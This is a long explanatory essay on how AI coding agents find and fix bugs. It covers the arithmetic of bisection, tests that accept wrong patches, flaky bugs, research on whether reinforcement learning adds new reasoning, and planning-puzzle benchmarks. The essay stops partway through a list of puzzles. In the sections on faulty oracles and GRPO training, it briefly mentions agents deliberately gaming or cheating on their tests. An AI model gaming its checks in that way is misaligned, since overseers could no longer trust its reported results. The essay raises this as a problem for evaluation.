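Suppose a program worked last month, and programmers have made 1,024 changes since. One of the changes broke it, and each is equally likely to be the culprit. The number of tests needed to find it depends on the strategy:

| Strategy | Tests on average | Time at 6 hours a test |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a change at random each time, with no memory of earlier tests | 1,024 | 256 days |
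| Test the changes one at a time and cross them off | About 512 | 128 days |
| Split the remaining changes in half with each test | 10 | 2.5 days |

To use halving, a programmer tests the program as it was after the first 512 changes. If it fails, the faulty change is among those 512; otherwise it came later. The next test narrows the search to 256 changes, the one after that to 128, and after ten tests only one is left. Git, a widely used program for recording the history of code, does this with the command `git bisect`. Once the programmer names a version that worked and one that doesn't, `git bisect run` can automate the whole search with any test command.

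No strategy based on yes-or-no tests can guarantee finding one culprit among 1,024 suspects in fewer than ten tests, because ten answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, just enough to tell the suspects apart. Testing a single suspect is inefficient because the answer is nearly always "not this one", which the programmer could have guessed. Doubling the list to 2,048 adds one test if the programmer halves the list each time, and about 512 on average if the programmer checks suspects one by one.

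The table shows the separate effects of two abilities in the definition of deliberate general reasoning. Remembering what earlier tests have ruled out halves the work, and choosing tests that distinguish between the remaining possibilities cuts it by another factor of 50. Kargupta and colleagues found that models recheck what they have already verified. At least in this example, that is a less serious problem than choosing uninformative tests would be.

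Halving only works on problems with some structure. `git bisect` assumes that once a change has broken the program, every later version fails too. If there is no earlier working version, a programmer can instead halve the computation by checking whether the data are already wrong midway through. That requires knowing what correct data would look like at that point, which usually takes an understanding of the program. Zeller took such a step when he checked the sorting routine's input.

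Some problems also need many steps in a row, and several short attempts cannot replace one long one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model gets a shuffled list of links between numbered points and must say which of two points can be reached from a given start. In one version, the links form two separate paths of equal length, so the model has to follow the path link by link. They analysed a simplified model of a chain of thought that can look up the neighbours of one point at a time. If an attempt makes fewer lookups than about half the number of links in the path, it is right exactly half the time, and so is a majority vote over a million such attempts.

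In another version, the route has a series of forks, with a short and a long way round at each. A short attempt has to guess right at nearly every fork. If the chance is one half each time, it gets through ten forks about once in 1,024 attempts, and each further fork doubles that number. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that the number of short attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of forks. In experiments, real models also needed many more attempts to make up for a small cut in the length of each.

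Tracing a wrong value back through twenty functions is a similar task. Many quick guesses about where it came from may all stop too early, while one long, careful trace finds the source. The advantage also appears outside artificial puzzles. In tests of small reasoning models, *L1* (2025) compared longer reasoning with a majority vote over several shorter answers, using the same total amount of text. Voting was almost always worse, though it improved some results by more than 10%.

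### When a half-finished fix looks like a failure

Suppose 100 lines of a program might be wrong, each with one possible correction, and exactly two need correcting. Applying all 100 corrections would fail because any unnecessary edit breaks something else. If the test passes only when both defects are fixed, the programmer has to search pairs of edits, and there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 of them. Trying the pairs one at a time takes about 2,475 tests on average. With three defects, there are 161,700 combinations.

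When a test fails because of more than one defect, a programmer who fixes one of them still sees a failing test and may discard the fix. Trial and error does badly in this case, even though the test is easy to run and completely reliable, because a correct first step gives the same result as a mistake.

If the programmer can see that fixing one defect helped, the problem becomes easy. They can try the 100 edits one at a time, keeping any that bring an improvement, and will find both defects after about 67 tests on average. Separate tests for each part of the program may be enough to reveal the improvement, or a log message may show that an intermediate value is now correct even though the final output is still wrong.

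Reasoning can provide the same information without a new test. If the first defect would make a customer's balance negative, and the balance is positive after the edit, the edit probably fixed that defect. The programmer keeps it and looks for a second cause of the test failure. An agent that judges an edit only by whether the final test passes will miss that the edit helped.

### What if the tests accept wrong patches?

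Suppose 1% of a model's patches are correct and always pass the tests, but 2% of its wrong patches also pass. Out of 10,000 patches, all 100 correct ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones would pass, so only about a third of the 298 passing patches would be correct. Generating 100,000 patches would produce ten times as many passing patches of both kinds, so the proportion would stay the same.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for this. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* the probability that it is accepted at all. If a system makes *N* attempts and submits one of the accepted patches at random, the chance that it submits a right one is:

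(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The second factor, the chance that at least one patch passes, approaches 1 as the number of attempts increases. The first factor stays at 0.01/0.0298, or about 34%, so repeated attempts can't raise the overall probability above that.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one patch is right | Chance that the submitted patch is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
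| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 33.6% |

The middle column shows what pass@k measures when the researcher can always recognise the right patch, and the last column shows what the user gets. The two columns stay close for small numbers of attempts, which is one reason people can overlook the problem.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on short programming tasks. They accepted any solution that passed the ordinary tests, then checked it against a much larger set. Weaker models were more likely to produce solutions that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, even with unlimited attempts. Stronger models have since replaced all of them, but the same arithmetic puts a ceiling on any model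 whose oracle accepts wrong answers.

When tasks vary in difficulty, patches that pass on later attempts are also less likely to be right. In Stroebl and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. On the first attempt, about 84% of the answers that pass are right. If the first answer fails, the task is probably hard, with the chance rising from 42% to 83%. An answer that passes on the second attempt is therefore right only 58% of the time, and one that passes on the third is right 42% of the time.

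If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best choice here would be to stop after two attempts, even if further attempts took no compute. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was often below ten. A coding agent's solution therefore deserves more suspicion if it passes the tests on the twentieth try than if it passes on the first.

Better models still need better tests, because their mistakes are harder to catch. On one of the same sets of tasks, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong answers from a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, because a strong model gives far fewer wrong answers to begin with. If it is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its mistakes, about 97% of its passing answers are right.

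Researchers who worked on automatic bug fixing met this problem before language models could write patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two programs that made patches from templates, for example by adding a condition to an `if` statement. On 69 real defects, typically hundreds of wrong patches, and up to a thousand, passed the tests for every correct one. For the programming language PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other project in the study, the ratio was only tens to one.

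Long and Rinard also found that giving the programs more kinds of patch to try often led them to fix fewer bugs. The larger search took longer and found more wrong patches that passed the tests before it reached the right one. Language models propose much better patches than those templates did, but widening the search without improving the tests can still reduce the number of bugs fixed.

The choice of checker can matter as much as the number of attempts. In *SWE-World* (2026), a model that solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt made up to eight attempts at each issue, and a separate checker model chose which one to submit. The result rose to 68.2% with one checker, but only to 59.4% and 59.6% with two others.

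A second check helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the example with 10,000 patches, a second set of tests that also accepts 2% of wrong patches, independently of the first, would leave 100 right patches and about 4 wrong ones. Asking several models to judge the same answer often helps less than this suggests. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. On hard science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, taking the majority of nine verdicts improved the results by up to 4.8 percentage points.

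Tests can also reject correct patches. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same patch. If the tests never accept wrong patches, rejecting correct ones only means that more attempts are needed. If they do accept wrong patches, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling on the success rate. In the example, rejecting half of the correct patches would reduce their share of the passing patches from a third to a fifth. These calculations assume that wrong patches pass by accident, and an agent that deliberately games the tests can do more damage.

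### Bugs that appear only sometimes

If a bug appears in 1 run out of 200, a single successful run after a patch is weak evidence that the patch worked. If the patch did nothing, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is 0.995ⁿ, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 598. A programmer who wants 95% confidence therefore needs about 598 clean runs, which take an hour and 40 minutes at 10 seconds each, or more than four days at 10 minutes each.

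Even this is too optimistic for trial and error, because "95% confidence" means only that a useless patch would fail the check 95% of the time. If 2% of the patches an agent tries are right, and 5% of the useless ones pass all 598 runs, only 29% of the patches that pass are right. The agent would need about 1,360 clean runs per patch to raise that share to 95%.

Understanding the cause can remove the need for most of these test runs. Suppose the programmer suspects that the failure occurs when one part of the program reads a file before another part has finished writing it. They can add a pause before the end of the writing to force the bad timing on every run. If the program then fails every time, this supports the hypothesis, and one run is enough to check whether a patch deals with that timing. If the pause makes no difference, that rules out the explanation without testing any patches.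 Reductions this large don't require finding the exact cause. Once a failure appears in half of all runs, five clean runs are enough for 95% confidence.

### What does the argument predict for different bugs?

The calculations show that being "easy to retry" depends on several separate conditions. Even when a bug has a reliable test that is easy to run, trial and error can still fail because partial fixes don't change the test result. The table gives the predictions of someone who thinks models rely on trial and error and lack deliberate general reasoning.

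| Bug | Quality of oracle | Cost of a trial | Number of candidates | Partial progress | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A function returns wrong answers, and thorough tests cover it | High | Seconds | Few | Visible, as more tests pass | Good |
| A recent change broke a feature that used to work | High, if a test shows the failure | Seconds to minutes | Many, but in order | Each test can halve the list | Good with a bisection tool, slow without one |
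| A program gives correct answers too slowly | High, with tests for the answers | Seconds to minutes | Many | Visible in the running time | Good |
| A user reports a fault that few tests cover | Low | Seconds | Many | Misleading | Many patches that pass but are wrong |
| Several defects together cause one failure | High | Seconds | A very large number of combinations | Hidden | Poor, and worse with each extra defect |
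| A failure appears in 1 run out of 200 | Noisy | Hundreds of runs | Many | Hard to see | Poor, unless someone makes it repeatable |
| A fault appears only on a live system with real users | Slow and incomplete | Hours or days | Many | Hard to see | Very poor |

People also find the bugs near the bottom of the table difficult, so a model's low score on them is not enough to confirm the argument. A fairer test would compare models with skilled programmers who have the same tools, logs and time. If the argument is right, the models' scores should fall more than the programmers' scores from the top of the table to the bottom.

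Counting the tests an agent runs would also help. If researchers double the number of suspects and keep everything else the same, an agent that chooses its tests well should need about one more test, while an agent that tries suspects one by one should need twice as many. The count would therefore distinguish the two agents even when both fix the bug. The result would be weaker evidence of reasoning if the scaffold told the agent to use `git bisect`, because the agent would not have had to think of the strategy itself.

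### Can engineers supply the missing structure?

Engineers can often move a bug from the lower part of the table to the upper part by adding tests, recording more of what the program does, or ordering the possible causes so that an agent can rule out half of them at a time. The model stays the same, but each attempt uses fewer resources or provides more information.

Additional tests raise the limit set by a faulty oracle. If they reduce the share of wrong patches that pass from 2% to 0.1%, the share of passing patches that are right rises from a third to 91%. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* describes how inputs on which passing patches misbehaved were turned into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. Each test was kept only if the known correct patch passed it. This check is possible in training, but nobody has the correct patch for a new bug yet, and a mistaken test could reject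 it.

A simpler safeguard is to check the test itself. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026), the scaffold takes each test meant to reproduce the bug and runs it on both the original and the patched code. If the test passes on both, it has not detected the bug, and the patch gets no credit. Asking the agent to review its own work was a weaker check. Between 78% and 85% of these reviews led to no change in the code, though some of the patches may already have been correct.

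Logging makes partial progress visible. In the example with two defects, a log that showed when the first was fixed would cut the average from about 2,475 tests to 67. But a large program produces too much data to record everything, so somebody has to decide what to record, and choosing well requires some idea of what might be wrong.

Outside structure removes the limit if engineers can build it without first solving the bug and the remaining search is small enough to run. `git bisect` meets both conditions for many recently introduced bugs, because it works the same way whatever the cause. A team moving a program to a new language can similarly compare the new version's output with the old one's on as many inputs as it likes, and the old output is a good reference except where the old program was itself wrong.

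Extra structure helps less if nobody knows what the program should do, or if the failure depends on events that engineers can't recreate. It also does little when each trial takes six hours and the suspected causes have no useful order. In these cases, someone has to work out from the existing evidence which few trials are worth running.

It also matters whether an engineer or the agent provides the structure. An engineer who studies each bug and tells the agent where to add a log message has done much of the diagnosis. If the agent chooses the place itself because two explanations predict different values there, its choice meets the definition of deliberate general reasoning.

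## Does reinforcement learning create new reasoning or select what was already there?

An agent will choose an informative test without prompting only if its training has made that choice likely. Most of what a model can do comes from learning to predict text during pre-training, which produces a base model. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can then teach the base model new ways of reasoning or only makes it use existing ones more often.

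### How the training works

Many developers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt by comparing it with other attempts at the same problem. One round goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, for example 16.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
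3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's "advantage".
4. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more likely in that context, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less likely.

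If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, about +1.73, and each failure scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. A success scores higher when successes are rarer, so a single success in 16 attempts scores +3.87, while each of 15 successes scores +0.26.

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 16 succeed. When a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains no success 98.4% of the time (0.999¹⁶), so the model learns from only about one group in 63. At one success in 100,000 attempts, it learns from about one group in 6,250. GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally, which is why much of the dispute is about what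 base models can do.

### One verdict for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose an agent spends 2,000 tokens searching the wrong file, then notices the real cause of a bug and fixes it. Training makes both the useless search and the diagnosis more likely. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as a fundamental limitation of GRPO, because the final result gives no direct credit to the intermediate steps.

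Repetition partly solves the problem. A useful step appears more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so over many groups training makes it more likely, while the effects on a useless step tend to cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. If correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning, and the groups are large, correct reasoning gets a positive advantage on average and flawed reasoning a negative one.

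The strength of the effect depends on the oracle. Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning, and 90% of those earn the reward, as do 10% of the flawed attempts. Under the formula from Wen and colleagues, correct reasoning scores +1.46 on average and flawed reasoning scores −0.36. If the tests are weak and 80% of flawed attempts earn the reward, the scores shrink to +0.21 and −0.05. Training reinforces flawed reasoning if it earns the reward more often than correct reasoning does, which may happen when an agent can cheat on its tests.

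### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They reasoned that if training had taught a model something new, the model should solve problems that the original could not solve even with many attempts. So they measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, with *k* as high as 1,024 on some tests.

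| Task | Models before training | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six sets, from school word problems (GSM8K) to a 2024 competition (AIME) |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

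The trained models did better on all three kinds of task with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics and science set, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained one when each had 128 attempts per problem.

Training can cause such a crossing by raising the success rate on some problems while lowering it on others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But the trained model can now solve only the first problem, so its average can't exceed 50%, and the original model overtakes it once both get seven attempts at each problem.

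On the 30 AIME problems, one original model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. On one range of LiveCodeBench problems, the trained model solved 20, and the original had solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model more efficient at finding reasoning paths it already had but doesn't add new ones.

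They also checked whether the original models had reached correct answers by luck. They read each model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model had at least one for 23 of 25. The original model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests it could have written them, but this check covered only two problems.

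Distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. So the networks could have learned to solve more problems than reinforcement learning taught them to.

However, Yue and colleagues' results are less uniform than their conclusion. They trained six versions of one model, each with a different algorithm, and tested them on competition problems held back from training. The original model solved 69.1% of these problems within 256 attempts, and three of the trained versions solved slightly more (69.2% to 69.7%). Longer training with GRPO, one of the algorithms, did reduce the range of problems the model solved. Between steps 150 and 450, its success rate with one attempt rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while its success rate within 256 attempts fell from 68.3% to 63.9%.

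The models in this study also answered in a single response, without running code and reacting to the result. Yue and colleagues suggest that repeated interaction with an environment might let models learn something new, and coding agents interact in this way.

### Longer training and stricter scoring

Liu and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA, argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments stopped too soon and trained on too few kinds of tasks. They train for more steps on more varied tasks, and periodically reset the reference model, an earlier copy that training keeps the current model close to. They report that the trained model can still outperform its base model even when both get many attempts, although Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also acknowledges some loss of range.

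Other results suggest that such expansion is still limited. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) tested models after further training on problems their base model had failed to solve, and counted how many they solved within 1,024 attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning made only modest gains, while distilled ones gained considerably more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report, describes cancelling a long training run because the base model had solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model only 19. A one-problem difference is weak evidence, and the report acknowledges that it did not test *ProRL*'s recipe.

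Wen and colleagues object to pass@k itself, because it counts a right answer however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, a measure they call CoT-Pass@K. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, and had another model judge each chain of thought several times.

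The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data had been collected. The two models differed little on two easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems that the training had not covered.

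This weakens Yue and colleagues' evidence from mathematics but not their evidence from programming, where the original models also overtook the trained ones. Code that passes a good set of tests is rarely a lucky guess. The judge could also have made mistakes, though Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. They tested only one pair of models in detail.

### Can training combine old skills into new ones?

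In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented the skills they tested so that they would not have to work out what a model had seen before. They wrote 25 functions that change a piece of text, for example by removing repeated letters, and gave them meaningless names such as `func_16`. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned what each function did from worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for predicting the output of two nested functions, such as `func_2(func_16(x))`, with their definitions hidden.

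The tests used functions that did not appear in reinforcement learning, and nested them more deeply. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four. Reinforcement learning on single functions produced almost no success at these depths. Training the model to imitate its own correct solutions to the two-function problems did little better, never exceeding 2.6% on three functions.

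On these harder problems, the trained model's lead grew with more attempts. With five nested functions, it rose from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that Yue and colleagues missed such gains because they used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts, so the model had little need to learn anything else during training.

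The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had not learned the basics of Countdown beforehand failed completely. For debugging, this suggests that practice at combining steps in one setting could help in another, provided the model already knows the individual steps in the second.

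*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. The experiments used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the model's skill to chains of three to five parts if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains, but it gave no improvement if the model had practised only the separate parts. The results may differ because reinforcement learning here started with chains of at least three parts, while Yuan and colleagues started with two functions. If a model almost never solves a whole chain, almost every group of attempts contains no success, and GRPO can't learn from such a group.

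### What must pre-training supply?

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested this more directly by controlling all of the models' training data. They trained small models (100 million parameters) on artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied reinforcement learning on problems of different difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

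On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the success rate with one attempt but not with 128, which matches the pattern Yue and colleagues found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, improved success with 128 attempts by up to 42% on problems harder than any in pre-training. Training on much harder problems did not produce this improvement. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the 11-to-14-operation range the model's "edge of competence".

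They also varied how much the models had seen of a new setting, such as the same arithmetic in a story about different things. When basic examples from that setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Similarly, a model may need to have seen some code in an obscure programming language before practice at fixing bugs can help it there. However, results from such small models may not apply to large ones.

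### The strongest evidence from 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning can come from very few token choices. Training raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised it to 13.2%.

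The base model wrote 96% of the text, which looks like strong evidence for selection. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model, so ordinary training had unnecessarily narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. But a few changed tokens can redirect everything that follows them, and the combined answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's.

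Small changes in probability can add up to what looks like a new ability. If a proof needs 20 good choices in a row, raising the chance of each from 50% to 90% raises the success rate from about one in a million to 12%, even though the base model could already make each choice.

Ordinary training can also remove abilities. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), a model solved 91 of 150 problems after 50 steps of training. By step 275, it had lost the ability to solve 33 of them and gained no new ones. It solved none of those 33 in up to 2,048 further attempts at each, although it solved all 33 comparison problems within 64 attempts each.

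The best evidence that training also adds abilities comes from tracking individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) started with problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including problems from a test set not used in training. But the model also lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly hid the gains in the overall score. When the researchers restricted training to the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. *PRISM* (2026) likewise reports that an 8-billion-parameter model learned to solve programming problems on which its initial success rate was zero.

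A different training objective may help too. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method, MaxRL, with GRPO, giving each model 4,096 attempts at every problem in AIME 2025. MaxRL solved every problem that the base model and the GRPO model solved, plus three more, but this lead is slim. The paper analyses 15 correct answers to those three problems. If MaxRL found no others, it succeeded on about one in 800 attempts at them. A base model with no successes in 4,096 attempts could still have a true success rate of nearly half that.

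These results contradict the claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond its starting abilities, but they also show why it often doesn't. When a model trains on problems it already solves fairly often, the training mostly makes its answers more consistent, and too much of it makes the model forget alternatives. New combinations appear when the problems are slightly too hard for the model and it already knows the parts. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and the leading companies rarely publish similar comparisons for their own models.

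### Did DeepSeek-R1 learn to check itself?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had led its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero to check its results and go back after mistakes. Both habits are among those that debugging needs most. DeepSeek trained the model from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base using GRPO, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. It rewarded the model only for getting the answer right and following a required format.

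According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's answers grew longer and more accurate during training, and described an "aha moment" when the model began to reconsider what it had written. These passages often included phrases such as "wait". R1-Zero's text was also hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of readable reasoning before reinforcement learning, so R1 did not learn from reward alone.

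Other researchers then gave the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 mathematics problems (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). Its answers already contained words such as "aha" and "wait" and attempts to verify the problem. R1-Zero's answers included reflection more often, but those that did were not necessarily more accurate.

The habit of checking seems to grow during training. *SRPO* (2025) found little checking early in its training run, and clear reflection and backtracking later. *Logic-RL* (2025) tracked words such as "check" and "verify" and found that their use rose slowly and steadily. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) traced "wait" to the data that models see before reinforcement learning. So models probably used these words already, and the reward made them do so more often.

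The model may still have learned when to check its work. In Zhang, Lu and colleagues' experiment, the trained model wrote "wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. Inserting such words into the base model's answers by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the trained model's later choices. Deciding where to stop and reconsider seems to matter more than writing the word. In debugging, for example, a model gains little by writing "let me check" if it then runs a test whose result it could have predicted.

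### Training on software repair

Software repair suits this kind of training because public code contains a huge number of past bugs and their fixes. *SWE-RL* (Wei et al., 2025) used this record to train a model to read a description of a problem and the relevant code, then write a patch. The reward depended on how closely the patch matched the text of the developers' actual fix. This avoids having to run the program, but a correct patch written differently gets a low score.

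Wei and colleagues reported that the training also improved results on other tasks, including mathematics and general language understanding, although the model had practised only on software. Supervised training on similar data worsened results on those tasks on average. This is some evidence that practice at repair can help with other reasoning. But reinforcement learning could have strengthened a general habit that the base model already had, such as working through a problem before answering, so the reasoning may not have been new.

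A successor, *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), removes the need for a supply of real bugs. A single model learns through reinforcement learning both to plant bugs in working programs and to fix them. Because the bugs come from the current model, they can become harder as it improves, which may keep the training tasks near the limit of what it can do. Self-play gave better results than training only on repairing the bugs left over from earlier rounds.

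When given a simple prompt to plant bugs, the model converged on superficial one-line changes, which taught it little. *SWE-growth* (2026) uses examples of real, resolved issues to teach a model to plant more realistic bugs. A second model, which doesn't change during training, attempts the same repairs as the student, with a similar limit on its interactions. Bugs that only the second model can fix are hard for the student but known to be solvable.

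Self-play can provide almost unlimited practice, but mainly on bugs that a program can create and check. The two benchmarks used to evaluate it, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, also score patches by running tests. A model could improve a lot this way without learning to diagnose a fault that appears once a week on a live system. Yuan and colleagues' Countdown result makes some transfer plausible, but Countdown answers are also easy to check. None of these experiments measured whether practice on easily tested bugs helps with bugs where an agent can't easily try again.

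## Do reasoning models deliberate on problems they have not seen?

Puzzles and games test reasoning more cleanly than bugs do, because a researcher can generate hundreds of new problems, make them longer without changing the rules, and check every answer exactly. Critics of language models have drawn much of their evidence from such tests. But each result describes the models available at the time, and some of the results do not hold for newer models.

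### Can a model check its own answers?

A model that deliberates should often be able to tell when its own answer is wrong. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested this on GPT-4, a leading model of 2023 released before reasoning models, using 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, linked points must get different colours. In Blocksworld, the player finds a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and conditions.

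GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged in a second request whether it was right. If it judged the answer wrong, its criticism went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, an ordinary program that always judges correctly checked the answers instead. The simplest version repeated the original question, with no record of earlier attempts, until the program accepted an answer.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks and names the first error | Program checks 15 separate attempts |
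|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

GPT-4's checking made the results worse on three of the four tasks, largely because it rejected correct answers. In a separate test of its checking, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its criticisms often mentioned links that did not exist. In the Game of 24, it sometimes worked out that an expression equals 24 and still marked it wrong.

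The large gains came from making many guesses and using a reliable program to pick the right one, as the trial-and-error argument predicts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly mattered, but the Blocksworld results don't fit that conclusion well. GPT-4 solved 60% of those problems when the program reported only that a plan was wrong, and 87% when it also identified the first mistake. An error message from a failed test gives a coding agent similar help.

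This study tested only GPT-4, which rejected nearly every correct colouring. Reinforcement learning has since made checking much more common in reasoning models, so later models may not do the same.

### Planning under disguised names

Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld have the same logical structure, so a solver that used only that structure would do equally well on both. But GPT-4 scored 40% on Blocksworld and 4% on Mystery Blocksworld. This suggested to Kambhampati and his colleagues that the model was retrieving plans that resembled familiar text.

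In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 600 disguised ones. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Earlier models had solved less than about 5% of the disguised problems. Results like these helped change eggsyntax's mind. However, o1-preview solved only about 24% of ordinary Blocksworld problems that needed 20 to 40 moves.

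So disguising the problems still hurt o1-preview's performance, but it no longer made them almost impossible. People also find some logical problems much easier when the content is familiar. o1-preview's drop on problems that need longer plans is harder to dismiss, because conventional planning programs solve them easily.

A year later, the gap had narrowed further. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp) compared DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 with LAMA, an established planning program. GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA on problems with ordinary names. All three models did worse when the names were meaningless, though the loss was smaller than in earlier studies. GPT-5's results don't fit the claim that models can't plan without an outside checker, which was a fair summary of GPT-4's results.

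### What happens when a puzzle gets longer?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models have a limit that more thinking doesn't remove. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles whose size they could change:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** move a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** swap two rows of counters by sliding and jumping.
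- **River Crossing:** ferry pairs of people over a river in a small boat while obeying rules about who may be left together.
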